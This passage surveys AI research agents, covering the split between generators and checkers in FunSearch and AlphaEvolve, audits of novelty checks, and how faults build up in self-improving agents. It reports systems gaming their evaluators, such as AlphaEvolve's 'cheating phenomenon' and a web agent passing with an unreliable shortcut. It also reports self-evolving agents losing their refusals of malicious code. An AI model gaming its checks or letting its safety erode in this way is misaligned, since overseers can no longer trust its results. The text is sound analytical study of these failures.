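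Xu and colleagues scored the proposals with Simonton's formula. They estimated *p* from how many proposals expressed the same idea, *u* from the program's score, and *v* from a language model's judgment of how predictable success was. The table compares their method with the same instructions plus the full task description, and with two earlier ways of asking for creative ideas. The creativity and usefulness columns average the top 1% of proposals, and the other two columns average all of them.

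| Method | Creativity | Usefulness | Originality | Non-obviousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited description | 0.530 | 0.571 | 0.955 | 0.713 |
| Full description | 0.462 | 0.524 | 0.926 | 0.609 |
| Reasoning by analogy | 0.429 | 0.508 | 0.914 | 0.492 |
| Searching other fields | 0.369 | 0.531 | 0.871 | 0.263 |

The limited description clearly made the ideas less obvious. In a blind comparison, five researchers with PhD-level expertise also rated the method's successful proposals as less obvious than successful ones found by analogy (3.64 against 2.97 on a five-point scale). The gain in usefulness is less certain, because the difference of 0.047 from the full description is only slightly larger than the standard error of either figure. One per cent of 112 proposals is about one proposal, so the usefulness column roughly measures how good each model's best idea was. It doesn't measure how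 many more of the other ideas may have failed because of the added variety.

This way of encouraging unusual ideas does not change the model, so the earlier restriction has no effect when the same model later receives a full description of a routine task. A person with a permanently weak filter cannot turn the effect off between tasks. The result is therefore evidence against the view that an inventive agent must favor unusual ideas in everything it does, though Xu and colleagues did not measure errors on routine work.

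For selective retention, they trained a language model to screen proposals before the expensive tests. The training used pairs of earlier proposals, one from the best 5% on a task and one from the rest, and taught the model to score the better one higher. When it discarded half of a new set, it kept 82% of the most useful 5%, where random discarding would have kept 50%. Halving the number of tests therefore lost almost a fifth of the best proposals. Models given only instructions for judging proposals kept fewer of the best, and showing a judge four similar proposals with their results did not significantly help. A separate judge was apparently not enough unless it had learned from a large record of what had worked.

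Xu and colleagues then added both parts to an existing research agent, SimpleTES, and tested it on five of the tasks. The combined system achieved a higher final score than SimpleTES alone on all five, and needed fewer tests to match it. One of its programs ranked genes by how strongly their activity forms a spatial pattern in tissue, using a technique from chemistry for finding the lowest-energy path between two states. That program scored 0.918, compared with 0.906 for SimpleTES alone and 0.853 for the best existing method. On the two tasks where the researchers tested the parts separately, each part improved the final score, and the combination scored highest.

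The reduction in tests looks smaller when the screener's training is included. The screener was trained on 40,733 proposals with known results on the same twelve tasks, or about 3,400 per task. An agent can collect that many results when each test means running a short program, but not when each is a laboratory experiment lasting months.

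## Separating the production of ideas from their checking

In Xu and colleagues' system, a bad idea wasted only a test, because an evaluator scored every program before anyone relied on it. Many of the discoveries that AI systems have made in mathematics since 2023 depend on the same design. A generator that is often wrong proposes many candidates, and only the few that pass a checker leave the system. The system's error rate then depends mainly on the checker, although the generator affects how strict the checker has to be.

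### How strict the checker has to be

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good, and the checker accepts 9 of the good ones. If the checker also accepts 5% of the 990 bad ones, about 50 bad proposals pass, and only about 15% of the accepted proposals are good. If it instead accepts 0.1% of the bad ones, about one passes, and about 90% of the accepted proposals are good, even though the generator is still wrong 99% of the time.

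The general rule is easiest to write in odds. If the checker accepts a share *a* of good proposals and a share *b* of bad ones, then

good : bad after the check = (good : bad before the check) × *a*/*b*.

In the second case, the odds before the check are 10 to 990 and *a*/*b* is 900, so the odds afterwards are about 9 to 1. A more adventurous generator starts with worse odds. The table shows the share of good proposals among those accepted, for three generators and three checkers. Each checker accepts 90% of good proposals.

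| Good proposals per 1,000 | Checker accepts 5% of bad ones | Accepts 0.1% | Accepts 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 15% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 | 2% | 47% | 90% |

When good proposals become ten times rarer, *b* has to become about ten times smaller to keep the output equally good. A builder who can't improve the checker therefore has to choose between invention and a low error rate, as expected from the argument's third premise. With a nearly perfect checker, the builder hardly has to choose, but adventurous proposals take more computing time. Rejected proposals can still serve as negative examples, which made full breadth possible in the generation game.

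### FunSearch

The current form of this design goes back to FunSearch, a system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described in 2023 in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, chose problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to evaluate.

One of these was the cap set problem. It uses a grid with three positions in each dimension, where lines that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The goal is to find the largest cap set, which is a set of grid points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, far too many to try every possible set. But checking one set is easy, because any two points determine the third point on their line. For a set of 512 points, a program only has to check 130,816 pairs.

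FunSearch works as follows:

1. A person writes the evaluator and a simple program that builds a cap set. The program adds points in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. At first, every point has the same priority.
2. FunSearch takes two earlier versions of the priority function from a store, favouring those with high scores, and asks a language model to write a better one.
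3. The evaluator runs the new function and counts the points in the resulting set. It discards functions that crash, take too long or produce an invalid set.
4. The remaining functions go into the store with their scores, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The store is divided into several separate populations called islands. From time to time, FunSearch empties the worst half of them and restarts each one from a good program on a surviving island. This keeps the search from settling on a single approach too early.

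FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that only 4 of 140 runs found it. For a related problem, 2 of 5 runs found the best possible object, after about two million programs. Repeating that experiment would cost an estimated $800 to $1,400. Every set that FunSearch reports is valid, but a user who ran it once would probably not have found the 512-point set.

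The quality of the generator still affects how much the system finds. When the researchers replaced the language model with random edits to the code, the system fell well short of the best result even after more than 50 million programs.

### AlphaEvolve and later systems

FunSearch could change only a short function, and its evaluator had to finish within about 20 minutes. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can rewrite whole programs of several hundred lines and spend hours on one evaluation. It also needs thousands of samples instead of millions.

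A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve shows language models some earlier programs with their scores, and the models suggest edits. It then tests each edited program in stages, with the easiest tests first. Suppose a quick test takes a minute and eliminates 95% of the programs, while the full test takes an hour. Testing 1,000 programs then takes about 67 hours of computing instead of 1,000.

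On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, came from a method published in 1969.

In the matrix result, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searched for the 48 multiplications, rather than writing them down itself. One of its additions makes the program replace some numbers at random to encourage exploration, which the comments in the code call "hallucination". These random replacements did not damage the result, because the evaluator rounded every number to a whole or half number, which ensured that an accepted method was exact.

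Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and found that a less reliable generator can improve the results. Runs that used only a strong language model sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one too. The researchers suggest that the cheap model has worse ideas on average but adds variety. On one fairly simple problem, using the cheap model alone was the most economical way to beat the published record, at a total cost of a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not produce the most elaborate constructions.

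AlphaEvolve has also helped to improve itself. Novikov and colleagues used it to speed up the training of the language model it runs on, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now regularly uses the system to help design its next generation of AI chips. Other groups have built open versions, such as *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

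Other systems apply the design to proofs. A language model writes a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. *Eureka* (2026) notes that a basic loop of writing and checking solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. In *Eureka*'s proof service, Lean's nearly perfect check takes only 9% of the running time, while the language model takes 86%.

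### The mathematical results of 2026

In July 2026, an AI model helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about maps built from polynomials. Such a map takes several numbers and returns the same number of them. Its Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near every point, and the conjecture was that it is then reversible as a whole. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample he had found with the company's model Fable 5.

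The mathematician Terence Tao gives the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With *u* = 1 + *xy*, its three outputs are

- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*),
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output does not determine the input. For the second point, *u* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2, and the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. A reader can check the rest by hand.

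Finding the map is much harder. The determinant of a map like this could contain terms up to degree 18, and 1,329 coefficients have to vanish for it to be constant. Three general polynomials of the map's degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map. Formal verification was quick once the map was known. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which gives a proof written for the proof checker Isabelle, has the same date as the announcement. The counterexample settles the question in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case remains open.

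The other major case is the unit distance problem. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for every fixed δ above zero. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a disproof by one of its internal models. It showed that for some fixed δ above zero, there are infinitely many values of *n* for which some arrangement has at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

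Mathematicians had generally believed that Erdős was right, so a generator that proposed only what experts considered likely would not have found this result. The model used existing tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field, and a mathematician at OpenAI said it had not invented anything fundamentally new. But it had pursued an approach that people had not. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians.

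The Jacobian counterexample is a formula that one can test by substituting numbers, but the unit distance proof is a long argument and took more work to check. Outside mathematicians checked it, and nine of them commented on it in a companion paper. Formal checking has since taken over some of this work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the ten further results OpenAI released in August 2026 all came with Lean certificates.

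Even a perfect proof checker verifies only that a proof establishes the given statement. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a problem whose published wording was vague. The first AI proof settled one reading, but nobody was sure Erdős had meant it, so a second proof was needed. The checker also cannot detect that a result is old. On Christmas morning 2025, two amateurs announced that a language model had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published a solution in 1977.

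### When the check is slow, costly or an opinion

AlphaEvolve works only on problems that a computer can score, which Novikov and colleagues state excludes tasks requiring manual experiments. If an experiment takes two weeks and ten laboratories work in parallel, testing 1,000 proposals takes almost four years. At that rate, a search with two million candidates, like FunSearch's, would be infeasible.

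Experiments also give noisy results. Scientists often accept a finding if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. This test accepts 5% of the ideas that have no effect, as the weaker checker did in the first example. If only one idea in a hundred works, about 85% of the positive results will be false.

A laboratory can compensate for a generator that proposes much riskier ideas by making each test stricter, which takes moderately more measurements. It also has to run more tests for every success. With ordinary random noise, if the test must still detect 90% of real effects of a given size, reducing *b* from 5% to 0.1% takes about 2.2 times as many measurements. Reducing it tenfold again takes only about 30% more. More measurements don't help if the instrument is biased or the experiment measures the wrong thing.

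Plans are often harder to check than experiments. A simulation may leave out something important, and trying a plan for real exposes people to the mistakes the check is meant to prevent, as in the earlier example of customer complaints.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, use the term "verification gap" for the difference between what research agents produce and what anyone can verify. They rank checks by strength, with formal proof at the top, then running code and physical experiments, and a model's opinion at the bottom. They examined 24 working systems, mostly in AI research. Of these, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution records, which are needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% had any reported method for checking whether an idea was new.

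Ding and colleagues found no system from the language-model era with an externally validated check inside its loop. Nine of the 24 systems could run the whole research cycle and use the results to start again. In seven of these, the feedback amounted to mechanically re-running the process. The eighth was said to have a real check, but no outsider had confirmed it. The ninth had an externally validated check, but the system predated agents based on language models.

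These figures describe only what developers disclosed about a small sample of systems, and a system without published records may still give correct results. Two people who classified the same systems agreed less about novelty checks and autonomy than about released code. But a builder who wants to let such an agent act on its own conclusions needs to know *b*, and outsiders have little material for estimating it for most of these systems.

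When a model's judgment is the only check, *b* may also be high. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell its correct results from its flawed ones. Newer models are probably better judges, but a judge can still make the same factual errors as the generator.

### Checking whether an idea is new

Most AI research systems include a check that rejects ideas someone has already published. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audited seven such checks, and one of its own, on 1,060 proposals. Two of its tests show both kinds of mistake a checker can make.

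The first test used 380 new-looking proposals, rewritten from 95 recent papers. A check should reject a disguised proposal when the original paper is in its reference collection, and accept it when that paper has been removed. The second test used 400 ideas that a model had generated from older papers, selected because each contained something researchers later published. The reference collection held only earlier work, so a check should accept these ideas.

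| Check | Disguised papers rejected | Rejected with the original removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si et al. | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 95% | 31% | 39% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| ARC | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ClaimNov (Liu and colleagues) | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

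The check by Si and colleagues rejects nearly everything, so it looks perfect if only the first column is considered. Two others accept nearly everything. AI Scientist v1 caught every copy but would have discarded about half of the ideas that researchers later published. In the earlier arithmetic, its *b* is close to zero but its *a* is only 48%.

CoI-Agent and ClaimNov rarely accepted old ideas or rejected new ones, so a check can catch old ideas without losing many new ones. ClaimNov breaks each proposal into a few claims, finds the most similar earlier claims and rates how fully they cover each one. A stronger model then uses these ratings to judge the whole proposal. When that model judged from the nearest abstracts without the ratings, it rejected 11.8% of the later-published ideas instead of 1.5%. A rule that rejected a proposal whenever any central claim seemed old caught every copy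 but also rejected 57% of the later-published ideas. That rule is too strict because most good research combines old parts with something new.

The comparison has some limitations. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, disguised the papers, generated the ideas and was the judge in most of the checks. Another model decided which ideas had later appeared in print. Three of the checks didn't give a clear verdict, so Liu and colleagues had to choose a rule for deriving one, and a different threshold would have changed those checks' scores. The audit also gave every check a fixed collection of papers, whereas a deployed agent has to find the relevant papers first.

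### When the generator finds the checker's mistakes

The arithmetic so far treats *b* as fixed, but *b* can rise as the generator searches harder. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the checker and scores higher than any correct solution. A search through 1,000 candidates has a 1% chance of finding one. A search through a million will find about ten, and if it keeps whatever scores highest, its final answer will almost certainly be false. An evolutionary search makes this worse because it uses high-scoring programs as models for new ones.

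Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score without solving the intended problem, which they called a "cheating phenomenon". For example, some of their problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can test only finitely many points, so the search could find functions that were positive at the tested points but not everywhere between them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, has also raised its score this way, without solving the intended problem.

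A builder can keep the final check separate from the score that guides the search. The search can use a fast, imperfect test millions of times if a stricter test checks the few results that leave the system. The generator must get no feedback from the stricter test, because it could exploit that feedback. Georgiev and colleagues used separate checks on a geometric problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked for many prime numbers. Deep Think then wrote a proof that it works for infinitely many, and AlphaProof translated the proof into a form that Lean could check. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

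Someone still has to decide what to check when ideas are produced and checked separately. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the unstated constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A less careful generator requires more work on the checker. That work is worthwhile for well-defined mathematics, where one checker can examine millions of proposals, but less so for a one-off plan that needs its own checker.

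### Ideas whose value appears late

A strict checker can also reject an idea that would have become valuable with more work. A new method often performs worse than the old one at first because nobody has refined it. AlphaEvolve's staged tests save time by eliminating weak candidates early, but some of those candidates might have improved later.

The system can reduce this loss by keeping candidates that are not yet good enough to use. FunSearch stores valid programs even when they score below the record, and its islands give different approaches time to develop. The full system found the best possible object in two of five runs, while a version with only one island found it in none. That difference could easily be chance, but the single-island version's average result was also worse. The output was equally valid in both versions, so keeping weaker candidates used computing time and storage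 without adding errors.

A more informative score can also help. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues searched for cylinders that all touch each other. A score based on the distances between cylinders, unlike a count of touching pairs, gives credit for moving two cylinders closer together before they meet, and the search succeeded faster with it. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved the result on the one measure they cared about, perhaps because programs that do well in different ways give the language model more varied examples.

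These remedies work only when an idea shows some early sign of progress, even a faint one. If an idea's value depends on tools or questions that don't exist yet, no current test can distinguish it from the many ideas that will never be useful. The builder can store it using almost no resources, but someone still has to decide whether to put more into developing it, and making the checker stricter won't settle that.

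## How errors build up when an agent changes itself

After FunSearch accepts a new priority function, it uses the same language model to write the next one and the same evaluator to score it. A self-improving agent can change the parts that FunSearch keeps fixed. If it adopts a faulty editing tool, it makes its next change with that tool, and if it adopts faulty tests, every later change has to pass them.

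*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how an agent's evaluator can get worse in this way. If the agent revises the evaluator using outputs that the evaluator itself selected, each round may reinforce the evaluator's blind spots. A flaw can also keep affecting later versions after a test has exposed it. In an example from *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), new tests reveal that a program is flawed, but scores from the old tests still rank it above a correct repair, so the agent may keep building on the flawed version.

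### A model of accumulating faults

Suppose that each change an agent adopts has a 1% chance of introducing a lasting fault that nobody detects, and that the changes are independent. With *q* for that chance, the probability that the agent has no such fault after *n* changes is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each change an agent makes to itself has an independent 1% chance of introducing a fault, the chance of having no fault is about 90% after 10 changes, 37% after 100 (0.99^100), and below 1% after 500. For a 90% chance of having no fault after 100 changes, the agent would need a fault rate of about 0.1% per change.

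A check that is good enough for single results can therefore be too weak for self-change. In the earlier arithmetic, a checker that accepted 0.1% of bad proposals raised the share of good ones from 1% to about 90%. That is useful to a mathematician who will look at each result anyway, but if an agent adopts ten such proposals, the chance that all ten are good is only 35%. Many bad changes simply fail to help, so the rate of lasting faults should be lower than the rate of bad changes. But if a bolder generator raises *q* from 1% to 2%, the chance of no fault after 100 changes still falls from 37% to 13%.

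Real changes are rarely independent. One fault can make others more likely, for example by damaging the tests. This doesn't change the 37%, which depends only on how often a first fault occurs, but agents that have had one fault will tend to have more. If the first fault raises the rate from 1% to 10% per change, agents will average 4.3 faults after 100 changes instead of 1.

Faults can also cluster because some agents start with a worse checker than others. If half the agents have a fault rate of 2% and the other half have none, the average rate is still 1%, but 57% of agents have no fault after 100 changes. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its experiments. Failures to retain earlier abilities were concentrated in a few of the agents' paths, so average performance could improve while some agents became much worse.

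The simple model is too pessimistic when later work removes faults. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of finding and repairing each fault in every later round. After 100 changes, it then has an 82% chance of having no faults, and that chance stays about the same however long the agent continues. An agent can keep changing itself for a long time if it removes faults much faster than it introduces them.

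*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a related model, in which an agent loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules per generation, or about 40% after 50 generations. The 1% is only an illustration, and the survey goes too far when it states that this arithmetic applies universally. It also cites evidence that safety can look manageable until it passes a threshold and then collapses, which a constant rate of loss can't describe.

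### Memories that don't fit the task

Researchers at Salesforce measured what happens over hundreds of tasks in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. Their agents carried out tasks on websites and wrote notes after each one for use in later tasks. The language model, GPT-5-mini, stayed the same, so all the self-improvement was in the notes. The study compared two published methods:

- Agent Workflow Memory turns successful attempts into short step-by-step routines and shows the agent all of them in later tasks.
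- ReasoningBank draws general lessons from successes and failures and retrieves those that seem most relevant to the current task.

Neither method tests whether a note is useful before the agent starts to rely on it.

The researchers used three benchmarks. WebArena has 812 tasks on sites such as a shop, a map and the code-hosting service GitLab. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that also require the agent to understand images, and SCUBA has 267 usable tasks in customer management software. In each setting, an agent went through all the tasks three times, starting from an empty memory. After every task, the note-writing model received the benchmark's result showing whether the agent had succeeded. This feedback was better than in earlier work, which had used another model's judgment.

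Without a memory, the agent's best run on the GitLab tasks beat its worst by 4.4 percentage points. With ReasoningBank, this gap grew to 7.8 points. Across two methods and twelve groups of tasks, memory increased the standard deviation between runs in 17 of 24 cases, and by more than half in 11 of them. This is probably because early luck affects which notes an agent writes, and those notes affect how it does later tasks. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the effect depended on the model. With two other models, ReasoningBank increased the variation in 12 of 24 comparisons, which is what chance alone would be expected to produce.

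Task order had a clearer effect. The benchmarks' usual order tends to put easy tasks first, so the researchers also tried two random orders. The table shows the average share of tasks completed with each method.

| Task order | WebArena, Workflow Memory | WebArena, ReasoningBank | VisualWebArena, Workflow Memory | VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | 54.8% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
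| Usual order | 54.1% | 56.3% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| First random order | 49.1% | 49.8% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| Second random order | 49.8% | 50.7% | 52.9% | 56.4% |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points when tasks came in the usual order but lost an average of 4.5 points when they came in random order. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the gain about 23% of the time, so the method may not have helped even in the usual order. The loss was larger than the gain and appeared with both methods. But on VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better in random order, so shuffling doesn't always do harm.

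When the researchers read ReasoningBank's notes, they found many that were plausible but unusable. The agent often advised itself to complete a task through a website's API, an interface that lets programs use a site directly. This would be sensible for a programmer, but these agents could only use a browser, and the note-writing model did not have that information. Other notes recommended asking the user for confirmation, but no user was there to answer, so an agent that followed them could wait until its time ran out.

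In one case, an agent's improvised workaround became a bad habit. The agent had to say whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour, but the map site did not calculate a route. The agent took the coordinates from the page's web address, calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, added 30% and correctly answered yes. The benchmark checked only for the word "yes", so the agent passed and recorded its method as a reliable fallback. The method gives correct answers only occasionally, but the earlier an agent recorded it, the more often it came up in later map tasks.

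This is the closest the study comes to a failure caused by invention. The unusual idea worked the first time, but the agent did harm by turning that one success into a general rule. Testing the idea on a few other routes would probably have prevented this. The benchmark also sometimes scored answers incorrectly. One agent correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00 on a certain day, but it failed because the scoring program was looking for "0". The agent then wrote a note recommending a search for purchases under other accounts.

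To test whether missing information caused the loss, the researchers also gave the note-writing model the scoring rules for each finished task, reports of failed actions, and a list of kinds of advice to avoid. Success on WebArena rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first random order and by 1.1 points in the second. The researchers calculate that this recovered 31% of the loss. Poor feedback therefore explains part of the loss, and nobody has yet explained the rest. Novelty-seeking is an unlikely cause, because both methods are designed to help an agent reuse what it has learned, and neither rewards new ideas.

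### Safety losses along four routes

Self-improvement can also weaken an agent's limits. *Your Agent May Misevolve* examines four parts that an agent can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the series of steps it follows on each task). The table gives one main result for each. The figures for the model come from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

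| Part | How the agent changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained on computer tasks that it set for itself | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | Stored strategies from three rounds of software repairs | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Tools | Wrote a tool and reused it in a riskier situation | Unsafe results | no figure | 65.5% |
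| Workflow | Searched for a better coding workflow for 20 rounds | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

Sometimes safety declined gradually. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model trained this way became less safe, and safety fell steadily in two that the researchers followed for 200 training steps. This kind of decline occurred even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful.

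In a simulated customer service job, the agent's behaviour stayed stable for more than 50 rounds, then changed abruptly. The agent refunded a customer who had made an unreasonable request, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. The researchers measured this with only ten test questions at a time, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the case shows how a single accepted mistake can affect many later decisions.

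The new workflow, which looked harmless, produced three solutions and then used another step to choose or combine them. Preferring the most complete solution makes sense for ordinary code. But when the request was for malicious software, the same preference could favour a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

The memory experiment compared an agent with a memory to the same agent without one, so part of the drop in refusals might have happened with any long technical text in the agent's instructions. In the tool experiment, an agent might, for example, write a program for unpacking archives and later use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. The 65.5% result has no baseline showing how often the agents would have made the same mistake if they had written a new program each time.

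In the memory and workflow experiments, the agent improved at ordinary coding tasks, and its feedback did not include safety. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) explains that selection that leaves out a constraint can keep changes that are no longer safe in new situations, even if usefulness and safety don't necessarily conflict. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* argues, more pessimistically, that safety measures reduce performance, so selection for performance alone will tend to remove them.

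Some of these agents created new tools and workflows, but the researchers did not compare bolder and more cautious versions of the same agent, so the results don't show how much novelty contributed. They did test a few better instructions. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety reminder to the workflow's selection step raised them from 5.6% to 13.1%. Neither instruction limited what the agent could try or restored its original level of safety.

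### Revising instructions with too few examples

An agent's error rate can also rise while the agent is trying to reduce it. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied this at Massachusetts General Hospital in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. They used Pythia, a system that revises its own instructions for finding symptoms in clinical notes and is unrelated to the language models of the same name. One agent reads each note and decides whether the patient has the symptom. Other agents explain its mistakes and rewrite its instructions, broadening them if it misses too many cases and narrowing them if it raises too many false alarms.

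The researchers used 200 notes to develop the instructions and another 200 to test them. Pythia began with only the name of a symptom and went through seven rounds. The table shows the F1 score on the test notes. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. The last column shows the result with a "guiding agent", a remedy the researchers tried.

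| Symptom | Share of notes | First round | Seventh round | With the guiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Brain fog is a loss of memory and concentration that can follow COVID-19. Pythia swung between finding every case of it and finding none. Its accuracy stayed at 95–97% even when it found none, because a program that always answers "no" is correct on 97% of the notes.

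Poor feedback is the most likely cause. Only about six of the 200 development notes concerned brain fog, so one note could change the share of cases found by 17 percentage points. Pythia was designed to go back to its previous instructions when a revision lowered the F1 score on the development notes, but with so few cases it could easily keep a revision that scored well by chance. Random sampling can't explain the swings, because the language model ran at temperature 0. Cagan and colleagues conclude that instability is worse for rarer symptoms. The result for brain fog fits this, but the score for shortness of breath, the most common symptom, fell further than the score for chest pain.

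Whenever a round brought no improvement, the guiding agent told Pythia to abandon its current approach and explore another. For brain fog, this raised the F1 score on the development notes to 0.47 but reduced it to zero on the test notes. The push to explore contributed to this failure because each new direction gave Pythia another chance to fit the peculiarities of six notes. For shortness of breath, which had about 46 cases to learn from, the guided system matched the first round's score. Exploration therefore seems to have done the most harm where the feedback was weakest.

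A second remedy, a "selector agent", worked better. It let all seven rounds finish and then chose the instructions that scored best on the development notes. This prevented the collapse, and for brain fog the result was well above the 0.058 achieved by a list of terms chosen by experts. CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the research group's own summary, concludes that it is better to let such a process run and then pick the best outcome.

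The results support going back to an earlier version, but they don't show that the extra rounds were useful. The selector chose the first round for all three symptoms, so stopping there would have given the same scores. For brain fog, the second round's instructions would have scored 0.44 instead of 0.25, but this did not show in the development notes. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* found a similar tradeoff, where safeguards cut the rate of harmful changes from 12.4% to 6.2% but the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%.

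### Whether isolated agents must become unsafe

All these failures might have been avoidable with better feedback. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim that under certain conditions decline is inevitable. They argue that a society of AI agents cannot combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human correction and outside data, and unchanged safety. Their argument has five steps:

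1. An ideal probability distribution, π\*, describes the output of agents that meet human standards of safety perfectly. The further the agents' real distribution is from π\*, the less safe they are. Wang and colleagues measure this distance with a general form of the quantity kl from the bandit problem.
2. After the start, an isolated system gets no new information about π\*. If Θₜ is the state of all the agents in round *t*, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives *I*(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(π\*; Θₜ), where *I* is the amount of information that the state carries about π\*. In the same way, a photocopy of a photocopy can't contain more of the original than the first copy did.
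3. In each round, the agents train on a finite sample of their own output. A response with probability *p* is missing from a sample of *N* outputs with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. A safe response that occurs once in a thousand outputs is therefore missing from 37% of samples of a thousand.
4. If neither the response nor anything similar is in the sample, training does nothing to preserve it. Wang and colleagues assume that its probability then tends to fall.
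5. The agents gradually lose rare safe responses, so they move away from π\*. They either produce more unsafe output or keep to a narrow range of safe output.

The second step doesn't fully support the claim, because the inequality shows only that the information can't increase. It could stay the same forever. A computer can store an exact copy of the original safety rules, or of the whole original model, and use it to test every new version. The argument rules this out only by assuming that every agent retrains on the latest sample in every round. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the agents with the original model at intervals and restoring an earlier version if they have drifted too far. If a program makes the comparison and the stored model is part of the system, the system is still isolated by their definition, so their remedy suggests a way around the impossibility.

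Knowing about safety is also different from behaving safely. An agent could know exactly what people consider harmful and do it anyway, or it could follow a simple rule without representing the reasons for it.

The decline depends on the assumption in step 4. That assumption is plausible for agents that train on small samples of their own output, since correct methods disappeared for a similar reason in the simulations of GRPO. But whether it holds depends largely on what counts as a similar response. If a model has one general habit of refusing harmful requests, training on the common refusals in the sample may preserve the rare ones. The theorem also starts from a stage when the agents have almost stopped producing some safe responses. Wang and colleagues conclude from it that isolated systems "typically" get worse, which is a tendency under certain conditions and a weaker result than an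 impossibility.

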